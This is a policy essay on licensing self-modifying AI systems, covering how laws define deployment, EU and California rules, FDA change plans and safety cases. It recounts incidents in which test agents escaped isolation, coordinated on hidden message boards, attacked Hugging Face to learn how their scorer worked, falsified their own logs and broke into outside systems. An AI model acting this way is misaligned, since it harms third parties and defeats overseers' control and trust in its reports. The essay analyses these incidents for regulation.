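Under the rule, a developer would need permission to deploy a self-modifying system but not to build one, so the law has to define when deployment begins. System E, the model that does most of the research on its successor, might only ever run inside one laboratory. If so, and if deployment means release to the public, its developer would never need permission to run it.

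### Five events the word could cover

1. Sale or public access. People outside the company use the model, usually through a website or a connection to the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can withdraw the model.
2. Publication of the weights. Anyone can download the model, alter it and run it. The developer can't recall the copies.
3. Internal use. The developer's own staff use the model in their work, for example to write the company's software.
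4. Use to train a successor. The model designs experiments, writes training data or grades answers for a new model.
5. Running the model in a test. The staff only want to measure what the model can do, but an agent with a command line still runs real commands on real computers during the test.

A later event in this order can be more dangerous than an earlier one, because companies usually put the most safeguards on their public products and switch safeguards off for some tests to find out what a model can do without them.

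SB 53, California's frontier AI law, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so it covers only the first two events. Giving someone the model mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. The law deals with internal use separately, through reports on risk. The main safety duties in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied before a developer used a model for anything beyond training it or reasonably evaluating it. That would have covered internal use and training a successor, but not most tests.

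### The EU's terms

The EU's AI Act has two triggers. "Placing on the market" means first supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use in the EU, for its intended purpose, to a customer or for the provider's own use.

The second term can therefore cover internal use, but only of systems. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that, in the Act, a model is essentially a set of weights and a system is a particular setup that puts a model to use. The duties on the most powerful models generally depend on placing the model on the market. The preamble exempts a company that uses its own model for purely internal processes, if these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect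 people's rights. The next sentence adds that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, so a laboratory and a regulator could each cite the passage to support opposite positions on internal use.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions. A separate exemption covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

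Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act tacitly assumes people can draw a boundary around a system at deployment, and that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They think both assumptions are less reliable for agents. In the summer of 2026, it also became clear that agents can do serious damage before they are deployed, at least as most laws define deployment.

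### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the agents in these training runs were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity knocked out the service. Security staff repaired it, but the people leading the response did not know that agents had been using it as a message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests.

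On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can break into software. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was about to release, and others on one of the research models. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it puts on its products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution.

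Agents stuck on these tasks set up a new message board. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. At the attack's height, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly took part. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but treated it as useful to the group.

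Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had got their answers. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been looking for the test's solutions, but agents had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks within hours of setting up the board. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so the attack did nothing for their scores. The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and succeeded at some points in about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated.

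The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

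### The other incidents

The attack was the largest of several incidents. A week after its first statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also entered four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. In May, according to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI agents had flooded RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

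In June an OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, says four government systems were involved. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and tests. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, in an email to a public inbox. Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

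After the news about Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations without anyone noticing. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, writes that Anthropic had failed to seal the test environments "due to a misunderstanding", and that Meta made a similar disclosure in August. OpenAI and Anthropic found several of these incidents only by searching old records, so there may well be others that nobody has looked for.

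### What a rule about release would have missed

OpenAI never sold, published or planned to release the model that did most of the damage. If the law had required permission only for release, OpenAI could lawfully have run the same test without applying.

GPT-5.6 Sol is a more complicated case because OpenAI released it on 9 July, the day after the test began. Under a release rule, a regulator would have examined Sol before its release, but would have been deciding whether to approve the public version, with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its product safeguards would have identified the attack as unsafe. A regulator could therefore have been right to approve the public version even though the same weights, without those safeguards, took part in the attack.

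A release rule might even lead to more tests of this kind. A regulator deciding whether to approve Sol would want to know how good it was at hacking, and the developer would have to run a test like ExploitGym to find out.

### The Commission's planned investigations

European regulators now have to decide whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The European Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Two days later, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the office had judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

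The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Under powers now in effect, it could fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

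Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies point to the research exemption, since both companies were testing their models when the intrusions happened. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could instead be treated as failures to assess risk during internal research. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Act requires the makers of the most advanced models to address risks that include loss of control and cyber offence. On this view, OpenAI had to address these risks because its models were already on sale in Europe, and it breached the Act by failing to deal with one of them rather than by running the test.

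The Commission's case against OpenAI is probably stronger because of Sol. The exemption covers testing before a model reaches the market, and Sol had been public since 9 July when the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. The Institute for Law & AI says whether Sol was on the market before the incident is "a rather technical question", but regards Sol as the more natural basis for a duty to report the incident. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly", so a report about Sol would also have to describe the research model's part. This argument supports a duty to report the incident, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had to assess the research model before running it.

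The Commission may have difficulty relying on the exception for real-world testing instead. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. OpenAI had planned a sealed test, although the agents were in the real world once they reached Hugging Face. Timing may also be a problem, because the duties on model makers have applied since August 2025 but the Commission could not impose fines until after the attack.

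If OpenAI had run the test with only the research model, the argument from Sol would not apply. To close this gap, the Institute for Law & AI suggests requiring companies to report incidents with purely internal models if these could foreseeably have a substantial effect in the EU, though it isn't sure the current Act can support that reading.

### Counting internal use as deployment

Slabe, a former policy adviser in Australia, proposes fixing the definition of deployment so that it includes "putting a system to use internally as well as releasing it publicly". This would clearly cover System E and any agent that writes a company's code or runs its servers.

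It is less clear that it would cover the case Slabe had in mind. OpenAI was testing its agents rather than using them to do the company's work, and a defence lawyer could argue that this isn't putting them to use. Training is even further from the ordinary meaning of "use", yet OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet during training. A law meant to cover testing and training should do so explicitly, for example by requiring permission before anyone runs an agent that can execute commands, whatever the purpose.

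The definition would also slow companies down much more under a permission rule than under the law Slabe proposes. His proposed offence applies only after an AI system has caused serious harm, and the company can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable precautions. Before any such harm, it could run as many tests as it liked, whereas under a permission rule it would have to wait for approval before each one. Suppose a laboratory saves a new version of a model every day for 90 days and wants to test each version before training the next. If the regulator took 30 days over each application, the approvals alone would take more than seven years. To avoid this delay, the regulator would have to give one permission for the whole series, without knowing what the later versions would be like.

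SB 27's waiting period would hinder research much less because it does not apply to testing, but that also means a test like OpenAI's could still go ahead.

Another option is to attach the duty to the company. In recommendations for amending SB 53, the Institute for Law & AI proposes that frontier developers report incidents with any of their foundation models, "whether released, internal, or still in training". Nobody would then have to decide whether a model had been deployed. Public information doesn't show whether the research model exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations, but that would no longer matter either. This works well for reporting, because a company has nothing to report until an incident happens. A permission rule for companies would still have to list the activities each licence allowed, which would reopen the argument about testing.

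### Regulating development instead

ControlAI's British draft has separate offences for the two stages. Section 9 makes it a crime to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligent system. The draft doesn't define either verb, but "operate" would naturally include internal use and probably tests. Section 9 still would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face unless the agents were powerful enough to overcome or get round the British state.

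Section 7 applies earlier. It covers activities designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development, which includes work designed to materially improve a listed skill, such as breaking into computer networks. (A second version of the offence covers recklessness.) If OpenAI had trained its research model in Britain to make it better at hacking, it might have committed this offence weeks before the attack, when there was still time to prevent the attack. The ExploitGym run alone would be harder to prosecute under this part of section 7, because it was meant to measure hacking ability, not improve it. That distinction would be weaker if a laboratory used the results to choose its next round of training.

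Because the offence applies so early, it covers a good deal of useful work. A company might train a model to find security flaws so that software makers can fix them. Under Section 7, it is no defence that such work was meant to produce benefits "of any kind", or that it was an adjunct to research for other purposes. OpenAI argued after the attack that defenders need these models to find weaknesses before attackers do. ControlAI would presumably reply that the same model can attack and defend, and that a state can't wait to see which it does.

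Like the draft's other prohibitions, section 7 doesn't provide for a licence. A legislature that wanted one could keep the section's timing and require permission before training begins, as ControlAI's earlier plan did, but the regulator would then have to judge a system that didn't yet exist.

### Testing a system before anyone has approved it

Researchers can object that a permission rule covering tests would stop developers from collecting the evidence they need to apply for permission. A regulator needs evidence that a system is safe, and much of that evidence comes from running it. Developers also can't avoid the most dangerous tests, because the AI Act requires adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and the voluntary code that accompanies it calls for results from a model whose abilities testers have drawn out in full. OpenAI said it switched off its safeguards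 to measure a model's full abilities.

Outside evaluators would have the same problem. If testing counted as operating a system, METR could need a licence to test whether someone else's model should be licensed. ControlAI's draft lets government inspectors "operate, test and interact with" a system, but section 9 has no exception for testing and also binds the Crown. A court would probably read the inspection power as an exception for inspectors, but a university laboratory would have no such power.

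Exempting all testing, as SB 1047 largely would have done, would leave out the attack on Hugging Face. A better guide may be the law on genetically modified organisms, which has separate rules for contained use in laboratories and for release into the environment. In Britain, the lowest-risk laboratory work requires only notice to the regulator, while the most dangerous requires consent. An AI law could let developers run low-risk tests after giving notice, but require a testing permit when they remove the safeguards from a model that is good at hacking. The permit would depend on the quality of the containment, so the developer wouldn't first have to prove that the model was safe.

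Such a permit might not have stopped OpenAI's test from starting. The company believed that its test environment was highly isolated, and an inspector might have agreed. But the permit could have required OpenAI to stop after any failure of containment, find the cause and tell the regulator before restarting. OpenAI would then have had to delay the run of 8 July, because by 5 July its staff knew that something had gone wrong with a service its agents used, and one team had seen agents on the internet weeks earlier.

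Researchers would lose time under that condition, but OpenAI chose to accept similar delays after the damage was done. It tightened its controls, in its words, "at the cost of research velocity", locked away the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. For a large laboratory, the permit would mostly bring forward delays and restrictions that it might face anyway. The burden would be greater for a small research group, which might have to pay for secure facilities to run even one dangerous test. Giving such groups access to a shared testing site may be better than exempting them.

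## Approving a system that will change

The main difficulty for a licensing rule is that the system will change after the regulator approves it. An application for System C, the coding agent that rewrites its own tools and agent code, would describe C as it was when the developer applied.

Suppose C has a property the regulator cares about, such as never sending files outside the company, and each change C makes to itself has a 0.1% chance of breaking that property, independently of the other changes. The chance that the property survives *n* changes is 0.999ⁿ. For 1,000 changes this is about 37%, so the chance that C has lost the property is about 63%.

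If C changes 50 times a day, it will change 1,500 times during a 30-day review. At the same 0.1% rate, there is a 78% chance that C will lose the property before the approval arrives. The regulator could make the developer freeze C during the review, but about half an hour after C started changing again, the running system would no longer be the one approved.

Real changes aren't independent. A later change might repair the damage, or the system might have a reason to cause the damage, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by removing the markers that a detector relied on. But the sum gives a rough idea of how safe each change would need to be. Fifty changes a day is 18,250 a year, so keeping the yearly risk to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 1.8 million. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need about 5.4 million changes without a failure, which would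 take one copy of C 300 years. Three hundred copies could do it in a year, if the tests were enough like C's real work.

If each change has a chance *p* of breaking the property, the risk after *n* changes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A regulator can try to make each change safer, which lowers *p*, or allow fewer changes, which lowers *n*.

### Fresh approval for major changes

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system that has passed its conformity assessment to undergo a new one after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using it. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example.

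The European Commission's *Article 43* lets providers of systems that keep learning after release make certain changes without a new assessment. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, the provider carries out the assessment alone. It must also decide whether a later change is big enough to require another. This is much weaker than a regulator's permission, and it is untested because the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for those classified by use and August 2028 for those covered by product rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments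 that postponed these duties, also changed Article 43, but the Commission's online text does not yet show how.

Even ordinary updates are hard to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the hypothetical example of a retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants. Retraining the system on the past year's applications sounds routine, but could make it slightly worse for some demographic groups. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist changes no code or training data, yet may alter the risk. CERRE points out that a provider can choose to define the initial assessment broadly so that fewer changes need reassessing later.

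This arrangement would be very hard to apply to C, because somebody would have to classify 50 rewrites a day, many of which might count as changes to its software architecture. The provider could document that C "may rewrite its own tools", but an assessor would learn almost nothing from this about the result. System D, which writes its own training data and updates its weights, is easier to describe in advance. Its provider could state when D retrains, what material it uses and how far its performance may change, although, as in the retailer's example, a steady average can hide a shift in who suffers the errors.

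A change that stays within the plan can also cause problems in other systems. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses AI to score patients' risk before surgery, and a separate system uses the score to decide how sensitive its alarms should be on the ward. The vendor retrains the scoring system on newer patients, as its plan allows, and the scores become more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system's thresholds depended on the old scores, so it may now work less well, even though nobody has changed it. The same could happen to any agent that used C's tools.

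### Plans that the regulator approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further than the EU by reviewing the planned changes itself. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022. A manufacturer submits a pre-approved change plan, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, along with its application to sell a medical device. The plan has three parts:

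1. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer expects to make. It also states whether the change will happen automatically, and whether every device will get the same version or each will adapt to its own hospital.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users.
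3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all of them together, and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

If the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change, run the agreed tests and release the update without a new application. If the update fails a test, it stays off the market. A significant change outside the plan needs a new application, and a change to the plan itself generally does too.

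One of the first devices with such a plan was Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. It gives live instructions for moving an ultrasound probe so that people without specialist training can take usable images of the heart. In one study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle in 98.8% of patients. The manufacturer could repeat this kind of test after an update, because cardiologists can judge the quality of the new images.

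The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for changing AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's authorised use. By mid-2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but apparently only dozens had an approved plan.

An improvement can fall outside the approved plan. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA imagined software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer has permission to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, and can release a new version that does so. But if the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer must go back to the FDA before advertising this, because predicting an event is a different claim from detecting one.

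C would make discoveries like this all the time. The Darwin Gödel Machine found that it did better by making several attempts and choosing the best, a change that nobody had listed. A plan for C could only list kinds of change, such as "new tools for editing files", and rely on the tests to catch the bad ones. An agent that changes 50 times a day would take those tests very often. If each harmful change has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. The developer would need a steady supply of new tests that C couldn't see or edit.

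D fits this approach better even though people can't read its changes, because predictability matters more than readability for a pre-approved plan. D repeatedly makes one kind of change, so a plan could specify the same tests after every update. The tests would have to cover old abilities as well as new ones, because the SEAL model got worse at answering questions about earlier articles as it learned from later ones. They would also have to check whether D still refused harmful requests.

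### Approving the company

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives a company a continuing duty to keep its system safe. First, the Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, with nobody watching the road, in the places and conditions it is meant for. Reed and colleagues describe this authorisation as effectively a driving test. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

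Each authorisation names a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", which must be of good repute, have enough money and be capable of doing the job. The company must make sure the vehicle continues to pass the test, including after software updates. If nobody in the vehicle could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The government monitors how authorised vehicles perform, and can investigate incidents, fine the company, or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Giving the regulator false safety information, or withholding safety information, can be a crime. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

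Under a similar scheme for agents, the regulator would look at how the company makes and checks changes. C's developer might keep every earlier version, try each new one on a small share of the work, and return to the old one if something went wrong. D's developer could do the same with each night's weights. Neither would need to list every change in advance, so this approach works better for C's inventions than a change plan does.

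But it depends heavily on monitoring, which provides weaker evidence when the system changes rapidly. If C does 1,000 tasks a day and changes 50 times, each version does only 20 tasks. If a version completes all 20 without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the version's failure rate is below about 14%. The company could combine the results from thousands of versions, but that would measure the reliability of its process for making changes. The combined results would be a poor guide if that process changed too, as it did in *Hyperagents*.

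An agent's failures are also harder to detect than a car's. A car crash leaves a wreck and usually a witness, but an agent that breaks into a computer system may leave only old records that nobody has searched. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the fact becomes an ineffective way to manage the risks of autonomous AI. They also note that rules for self-driving vehicles are hard to generalize because they are specific to driving. The same agent might write software and negotiate a contract, and the standard of a careful and competent driver has no obvious equivalent that covers both tasks.

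Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a system gets permission only if one company accepts responsibility for all of it. A licensing law for AI agents could require the same. One company may train an agent's model, another build its code and a third set its goals, and Reed and colleagues object that any one of them made responsible for everything would have to answer for risks it neither knows about nor controls. But that company would then have good reason to demand information from its suppliers, and to refuse a model whose developer could change it without notice.

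### Limits on the pace of change

California's SB 27 would limit how fast the largest developers can use AI to improve AI, without requiring approval of individual systems. From 1 April 2027, it would cap the share of their computing power they could use for frontier research and development, including training, experiments and running agents. It would also require a waiting period before they use a new or changed model for that research. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the waiting period. Focal News reports that the Governor's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust both every quarter.

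The cap limits research's share of a laboratory's computing power, so the amount of research can still grow. If the cap were 40% and a laboratory doubled its total computing power, it could also double the computing power it spent on research. The research might also become more efficient. If the efficiency TasteVal measured kept doubling every three months, the same amount of computing power would support roughly twice as much of that kind of research by the next quarterly review.

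The office would have to rely on the companies' own figures at first. According to Lifland and colleagues, no one would independently verify the companies' reports on computing power until October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the office would have no power to audit them before then. It could therefore revise the limits about six times before the figures were independently checked.

A fixed waiting period slows progress by a larger proportion as research speeds up. Suppose a laboratory takes 120 days to build each successor with the help of its latest model, and has to wait 60 days before using the new model for research. Each cycle grows from 120 days to 180, so progress slows by a third. If AI later cuts the building time to 20 days, the wait extends each cycle to 80 days, and progress slows by three-quarters. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the laboratory could keep working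 with its older models while it waited.

Anthropic's chief executive supports speed limits on recursive self-improvement, which he lists among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period for each of its models that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

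Lifland, whose organisation wants AI development to slow down, modelled how much this would delay AI progress. If the 60-to-90-day period applied to every small improvement from January 2027, AI that matches the best human AI researchers would arrive about two months later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day period would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

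Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks that estimate is slightly low. Stopping one activity for six weeks may therefore delay those abilities less than keeping new models out of research for two weeks.

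The limits would have little effect on C and D. Most companies running systems like them would be too small for SB 27 to cover. A very large developer's cap would apply to the computing power it used for frontier research, but self-modification can take as little computing power as the weight edits in Fan and colleagues' experiments. A cap might reduce *n*, the number of changes in the earlier calculation. Halving *n* from 1,000 to 500 would cut the risk from 63% to 39%, but each change would be as dangerous as before.

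The waiting period also ends automatically, even if no one has found the model safe. The office could delay a model's internal use for longer, but it would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The state would therefore have to justify a longer delay, whereas a licence requirement would make the developer justify using the model at all. Still, the waiting period would give the state time to examine a model before it was used to help build the next one.

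### Why no test works for every program

All four approaches would be easier with a perfect test that could determine whether any given system, or anything it turned into, would ever do harm. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out such a test. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour when run has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none does.

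The best-known example is whether a program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker always answered this correctly. A programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist. Alan Turing proved this in 1936.

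Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, published in 2021. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program, and write a new one that runs it and then, if it stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if the original one stops.
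4. The harm checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

A perfect containment system would have to let every safe program run and stop every program that would do harm, so it would need a procedure that could always tell them apart. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that no such procedure can exist, which makes containment undecidable. They also use Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide, for every machine, whether it is superintelligent. If they are right, a law cannot rely on a perfect test of superintelligence.

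The argument applies equally to ordinary programs that have no intelligence and never modify themselves, yet people check those successfully every day. The argument also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could follow it until it stopped or repeated a state. In practice, even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so a regulator couldn't use this method.

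A more useful solution is to let the checker answer "don't know". The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but a checker can still be right whenever it gives a definite answer. A licensing regulator can refuse any system for which the answer is "don't know". This would turn away some safe systems, but the regulator would never have to solve Turing's problem.

Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, already does something similar. It lets programs load small pieces of code into its core, where a mistake could crash the whole machine. An automatic checker first checks what the code could do and rejects anything it can't show to be safe. Some rejected code is harmless, but the programmer still has to rewrite it in a form the checker can verify. Researchers have also found faults in the checker that let dangerous code through.

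### What a restricted design would give up

C's developer could use the same method. It could put the controls in a small core that C can't edit, and let C write new tools only in a limited language. Every tool would have to go through the core to open a file or send a message. If the developer proved that the core never lets a file leave the company, that would remain true however many times C changed its tools. For that property, *p* would be zero and the risk would no longer accumulate, as long as the proof's assumptions held.

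Such proofs are possible for small programs. In 2009, researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, did exactly what its specification required. The work took about 20 person-years, including developing tools. But a proof covers only what people include in it. A proof about OpenAI's test environment that left out the internal service its agents used as a message board would not have covered the messages.

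It also requires an exact statement of what the system must not do. A developer can specify that C must never write outside one folder or spend more than $100. But nobody has a comparably exact definition of misleading C's owner, or of writing software with a subtle flaw that will hurt someone next year, so C could do either while obeying every rule in the core.

The restrictions would make C less capable. It would lose useful tools that the checker couldn't verify, and it might have to work without open access to the internet. It could not redesign the core, even if its new version was better. If the developer also kept C from changing its method of improvement, C would lose the kind of gain reported in *Hyperagents*.

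D is harder to restrict from the inside, because its behaviour depends on weights that people can't read. In 2017, researchers proved narrow safety properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. No comparable proof seems to exist for the general behaviour of a large language model, and D would need a new proof after every update.

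The developer could instead let D's weights change but restrict what D can do. A proof about the controls around D would then hold whatever D learned, but a general assistant that can't send messages, run code or spend money would be much less useful. If D could take few enough actions, it would resemble System A, the video recommender.

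## The evidence and the regulator an authorisation would need

A developer that restricted its system in this way would still need evidence to persuade a regulator that the restrictions worked, and the regulator would need people who could judge that evidence.

### What an applicant would file

An application for a self-modifying system would probably have five parts. The first would describe the system, including the files it can edit, the accounts it can reach and the changes it is allowed to make to itself, perhaps set out in a pre-approved change plan. The second would report tests of what the system can do. The third would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The fourth would explain how staff would monitor the system and shut it down, and the fifth would show that the developer had insurance.

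Existing proposals would require much of this. Under ControlAI's licensing plan, applicants for a training licence would file detailed plans for reducing risk, with procedures for shutting down any system that became too dangerous. It would also forbid systems without a safety case, even those too small to need a licence. Khanna's agency would set standards for sealed test environments and kill switches, according to Stan, so applicants would know what to build.

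A regulator needs evidence of how a system tends to behave, as well as tests of its ability. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three methods: fixed sets of test problems, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, which tries to draw out bad behaviour. If System C, the coding agent, rewrote its tools 50 times a day, its developer could rerun the fixed tests automatically after each change but couldn't repeat a two-week audit each time.

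### A safety case for System C

Safety cases come from older industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to get the regulator's acceptance of a safety case before running an installation.

Suppose C's developer wants to run it for 90 days on one company's software, and claims that C will not send the company's files to outsiders. The argument could have four steps:

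1. Everything C sends out has to pass through one gateway.
2. The gateway blocks the company's files, even if C disguises them.
3. C can't alter the gateway, however it rewrites its own tools.
4. If a file gets through anyway, an alarm sounds and staff stop C within a minute.

Each step needs its own evidence. The developer could support the first with a map of the network and the results of hiring hackers to look for another way out, and the second with a report on thousands of attempts to smuggle files past the gateway. Evidence for the third might be permission settings or a mathematical proof. Evidence for the fourth might be drills in which staff planted a leak and timed the response.

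The first three steps all have to hold. If the regulator is 95% sure of each, and they are independent, it can be only about 86% sure that all three hold. The alarm is a backup that can detect a leak but can't bring back a file that has already left. If it catches nine leaks in ten, the chance of a leak that nobody notices falls from about 14% to 1.4%. But this assumes that whatever defeats the gateway doesn't also defeat the alarm, and an agent that has learned to disguise a file from the gateway might well disguise it from the alarm too.

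The first step, that no other route exists, is probably the weakest, because testers can search only where they think to look. OpenAI's agents found ways out of an environment the company had thought was highly isolated. A regulator short of time should spend most of it on this step, or ask the developer to remove as many connections as possible so there is less to search.

### Anthropic's risk report

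Developers have started to write arguments like this, with much broader claims, about their most advanced models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote one in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, partly as practice for obligations the company might face later. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe.

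By August 2026, the argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had eight main claims. Three of them are that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped the company's checks, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from lesser faults. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment.

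In October, three researchers at METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed this part of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

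Their best guess was that, as Anthropic had said, the models it had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

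For a licensing regulator, the reason a system is judged safe matters as much as the judgement itself. An argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause harm gets weaker with every improvement, and Anthropic itself lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. A system that improves itself could invalidate the argument for its own approval. A regulator that accepted such an argument would have to make the permission lapse when the system's test scores passed a stated level.

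Measuring a model's ability is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. The model had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so they could no longer measure how capable it was, and Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

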